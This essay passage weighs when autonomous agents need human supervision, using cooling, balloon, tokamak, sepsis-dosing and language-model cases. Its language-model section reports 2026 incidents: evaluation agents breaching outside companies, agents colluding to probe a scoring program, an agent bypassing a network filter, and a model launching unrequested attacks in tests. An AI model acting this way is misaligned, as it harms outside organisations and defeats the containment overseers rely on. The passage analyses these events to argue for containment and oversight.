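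They had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plant's own records, at about 300 new examples a day. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the later sensor readings for each possible setting. If μ (mu) is the average of their predictions for a reading, σ is the spread and *u* is the limit, the agent considers a setting only when

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A setting with an average prediction of 44.3 and a spread of 1 fails the test, because 45.3 is over the limit. A setting with an average of 44.6 and a spread of 0.2 passes, because 44.8 is under it. The agent is most cautious where its networks disagree, but the test does not protect against an error that all ten networks share.

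People did most of their work before the agent took control. Facility managers and engineers drew up 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. Others were too tight, which the team discovered when the old controller took actions the agent was not allowed to take.

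The team also found that its networks often predicted energy use from the current conditions alone, ignoring the proposed settings. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this because the old controller seldom varied many of its settings. To detect the problem, the researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the change in the prediction with what cooling experts expected. The average result of these checks became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version. The checks did roughly what Retzlaff and colleagues want explanations to do for specialists.

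An explanation might also have prevented a needless stop. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor that the 45°F limit applied to, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F. An operator who saw only the 47°F setting could reasonably have thought the agent was breaking the limit.

During operation, a person had to flip a switch to give the agent control. The old controller took over automatically if the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and either company could remove the agent by hand. Nobody had to watch each decision, because there was a safe fallback and decisions were five minutes apart.

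Later projects report similar gains. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours in a working data centre without breaking a safety or operational limit. However, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings elsewhere. Google reports that overheads such as cooling added only 9% to the energy its data centres used for computing in 2025, but that average also depends on the buildings and equipment, so it can't isolate an agent's contribution.

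### Steering balloons

Loon, an Alphabet company, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by moving up or down to catch a different wind, and its controller had to keep it within 50 km of a target. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learned to do this in a simulator.

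*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) is an account by the company's then chief technology officer. Engineers had spent years tuning the old controller by hand. The new one took a few weeks to train, on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, and the team put a separate safety layer around it. They first flew it over Peru in July 2019, near a balloon that used the old controller. Neither balloon needed human intervention, and the one with the new controller stayed closer to its target.

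A 39-day test over the Pacific followed, totaling nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power. Loon then used it in normal operations until the project ended in 2021.

Candido thinks steering the balloons suits a machine better than a person because it demands attention every minute to something that moves very slowly. A mistake usually means a balloon drifts out of range and people lose their connection for a while. The operators' knowledge was already built into the simulator and the old controller, so a person watching the flight would have had little to add.

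It is less clear that the task needed reinforcement learning. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that the uncertain winds and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025), Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues tested a planner that calculates a path through the forecast winds and frequently recalculates it. In simulation, it kept the balloon in range for up to 24% longer than Loon's agent, or 1.8 hours more a day, though it needed more computation during the flight.

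By those figures, Loon's agent stayed in range for about 7.5 hours a day in that simulator, or 31% of the time. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports about 55% for agents trained in Loon's own simulator. Results evidently depend a good deal on the simulator, so the planner's advantage might not carry over to real flights. But a planner also produces a route that an operator can look at, and a developer should consider that before training a network and then trying to explain it.

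### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion power research that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. In the 2022 paper *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained an agent to control a tokamak in Lausanne by setting the voltages of its 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The machine can hold a plasma for up to three seconds, so one run may involve 30,000 actions. Nobody could approve even the first few in time.

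The agent learned in a simulator and then ran on the machine without further training. Physicists chose the plasma's target shapes and positions and wrote rewards for reaching them. They also ended simulated runs that reached dangerous conditions, and steered the agent away from those the simulator modelled poorly. On the real machine, a conventional controller started each plasma before the agent took over. The agent produced several different shapes, and in one experiment it held two separate plasmas at once.

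People could examine each run before starting the next, because the tokamak needs about 15 minutes to cool down. These reviews also expose weaknesses that no supervisor could correct during a run. In 2023, Tracey, Michi and colleagues reported in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that the earlier agents had been less accurate than they wanted and slow to train. By changing the reward and the training, they improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that it would work with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction.

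### Dosing in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat this fall with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but how much of each to give is often uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an agent to make this decision in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*.

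The agent could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, divided time into four-hour periods and gave the agent 25 combinations of doses to choose from. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death. They then tested the policy on records from other hospitals, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy recommended.

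That doesn't show that the recommended doses saved lives. Suppose doctors give more of a drug to patients who look especially ill, and the records don't capture what the doctors saw. The drug will then appear more dangerous than it is. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) advises readers to ask whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors.

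They also advise readers to ask how many patients the result really depends on. A standard way to estimate how well a new policy would have done is to give each patient a weight:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The top of the fraction is the chance that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received in period *t*, and the bottom is the chance that doctors would choose it. The symbol in front means that the fractions for all periods are multiplied together. If the policy only ever picks one dose in a given situation, a single disagreement makes the patient's weight zero. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only about one patient in 262,000 would match it for 18 periods, or three days, so 17,083 admissions would probably contain none. Researchers can make the policy less strict, but a few patients may still account for most of the total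 weight.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (Jeter and colleagues, 2019) examined the agent's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. Raising that question takes medical knowledge, and it can't be settled by averaging results over thousands of patients.

A narrower decision is easier to evaluate. In the 2025 paper *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues asked only when to add vasopressin, a second drug, for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. They derived a rule from 3,608 patients and tested it on records from other hospitals. Doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients. The rule would have given it to 87%, and would generally have started it when the norepinephrine dose was lower. After adjustment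 for other differences, patients whose doctors had acted as the rule recommends had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

With fewer choices, more patients match the policy, so this evidence is stronger than the 2018 result. It still comes from past records, and a difference missing from those records could explain it. A hospital would need a trial that randomly assigned patients to the rule before relying on it.

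A doctor would have time to question an AI's dosing advice, but an explanation may not help much. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues tested 86 intensive-care doctors. The AI's recommendations strongly influenced the doses they chose, and adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanation's usefulness did not predict whether it had affected their prescriptions. The study measured influence, so it did not establish whether a better explanation could help doctors reject bad advice.

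### Language-model agents that reached outside systems

An agent built on a language model may read files, run programs and use the web during one task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testers cannot list everything such a flexible agent might do, and that thorough tests of long tasks cost more than most organisations can afford. They conclude that people have to assess the agent's actions while it runs. Incidents in 2026 support their point about the limits of testing, but also show how hard it is to watch agents in real time.

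In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

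The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published by OpenAI in August, says the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. Even at ten seconds per message, one person would have needed about 194 hours, or 24 working days, to read the messages. A supervisor did not need to read them to know that the agents should not be inside another company's systems, but someone or something had to notice the connection.

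Anthropic had similar failures. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

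On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried in September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

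In September, Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* These evaluators could challenge a test's design before it starts, which would be more useful than asking them to approve thousands of actions. It is too early to tell how much access they will have or whether they will prevent another incident.

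### The cases compared

The answers in this table are judgements based on the published accounts, and a different building or hospital could change them:

| Use | Measurable success | Faithful simulator | Reversible harm | Time to react | Person knows better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Yes | Not at the two sites | Mostly | Minutes | About the limits |
| Balloons | Yes | Good enough for flight | Mostly | Usually | Seldom |
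| Plasma | Yes | Within known conditions | Not always | No | Only between runs |
| Sepsis dosing | Only in part | No | Often not | Often hours | Disputed |
| Language-model agents | On some tasks | Only in part | Depends on the action | Often too little | Often, about what is allowed |

The cooling and balloon control agents went into routine use with little supervision of individual actions. Both had a clear measure of success and a small set of controls, and engineers already had a conventional controller that worked. The cooling agent did well without a simulator, so one missing condition need not rule out autonomy if the others are favourable.

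For sepsis dosing, the answers are almost the opposite, and the case for a doctor making the final decision is strong. For language-model agents, the answers vary by action. Editing a draft is easy to undo, but sending it to a customer is not. A single level of supervision for the whole agent would therefore be too strict for some actions and too lax for others.

### When supervision pays

Adding the cost of the supervisor's time to the earlier balance of prevented harm against needless stops gives a simple rule, offered here only as an illustration. Supervision pays when

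$$p \times s \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the chance of a harmful action, *s* is the chance that the supervisor stops it, *L* is the loss the action would cause, and *C* is the cost of supervising, including the cost of needless stops. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

A fast controller like the one for the plasma can run into trouble within milliseconds, so a person watching has almost no chance of stopping it. With *s* at zero, the left side is zero however large the loss, and paying someone to watch is a waste. If 1% of runs would damage the machine, at a cost of €100,000 each time, an automatic cut-out that stops 90% of these failures would save an average of €900 a run.

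Human review can still be worth its cost before the controller runs. Without protection, the expected damage over 100 runs is €100,000. If engineers prevent half of this damage by reviewing the reward and the limits beforehand, a review that costs €10,000 saves €40,000 net.

Suppose one in 100 of a dosing adviser's recommendations is harmful, the doctor catches 60% of the harmful ones, and each one not caught would cause a loss of €50,000. Checking each recommendation then saves €300 on average. If a check takes €10 of the doctor's time, supervision seems clearly worthwhile.

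But the doctor may reject good advice. If that happens with 20% of the sound recommendations and each rejection costs €2,000 in worse treatment, the average cost is €396. Adding the doctor's time brings *C* to €406, more than the €300 saved. The result depends on how much better the sound advice is than what the doctor would have done without it. If it is no better, rejecting it costs nothing, and *C* is only the €10 for the doctor's time. For sepsis, nobody has yet measured that advantage in a randomised trial of these systems, so a hospital has no good reason to take the decision away from its doctors.

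The value of *p* can also change quickly when a developer releases a new model. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026). The test was built to reveal such behaviour, so these rates don't apply to everyday use, but they suggest that an organisation should recalculate when it changes models, even if the task stays the same.

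### How the need changes by stage

An agent that runs alone may still depend heavily on people at other times:

| Use | Development | Learning | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Set the limits | Check the data and each new version | Compare with the old controller | Keep a switch and a fallback |
| Balloons | Build the simulator and safety layer | Little | Fly beside the old controller | Little for each action |
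| Plasma | Choose targets, rewards and limits | Little | Study each run | None during a run |
| Sepsis dosing | Choose the decision and outcome | Look for gaps in the records | Run a clinical trial | Decide on each dose |
| Language-model agents | Set permissions and build the containment | Watch for escapes | Watch for escapes | Approve actions that are hard to undo |

Retzlaff and colleagues are right that people matter at every stage of many projects, but the work differs so much that a single policy of "keeping a human in the loop" would help little. For example, if a plasma physicist had to approve each voltage, the machine would be unusable, but skipping the review of its limits might wreck it.

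Robots that share a task with a person add another difficulty, because the person and the robot adapt to each other. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) rates methods that only adjust how a robot responds to force as closest to industrial use. It finds almost no deployed systems that model the person as a partner.

Language-model agents can affect outsiders even during testing, which is usually assumed to be safer than use. The agents in the cybersecurity evaluations reached real companies, whereas a simulated balloon has no effect outside its simulator. For those companies, an evaluation with access to outside systems is already a deployment, so it needs working containment, a person with the authority to stop it, and an alarm that reaches that person while the test is still running.
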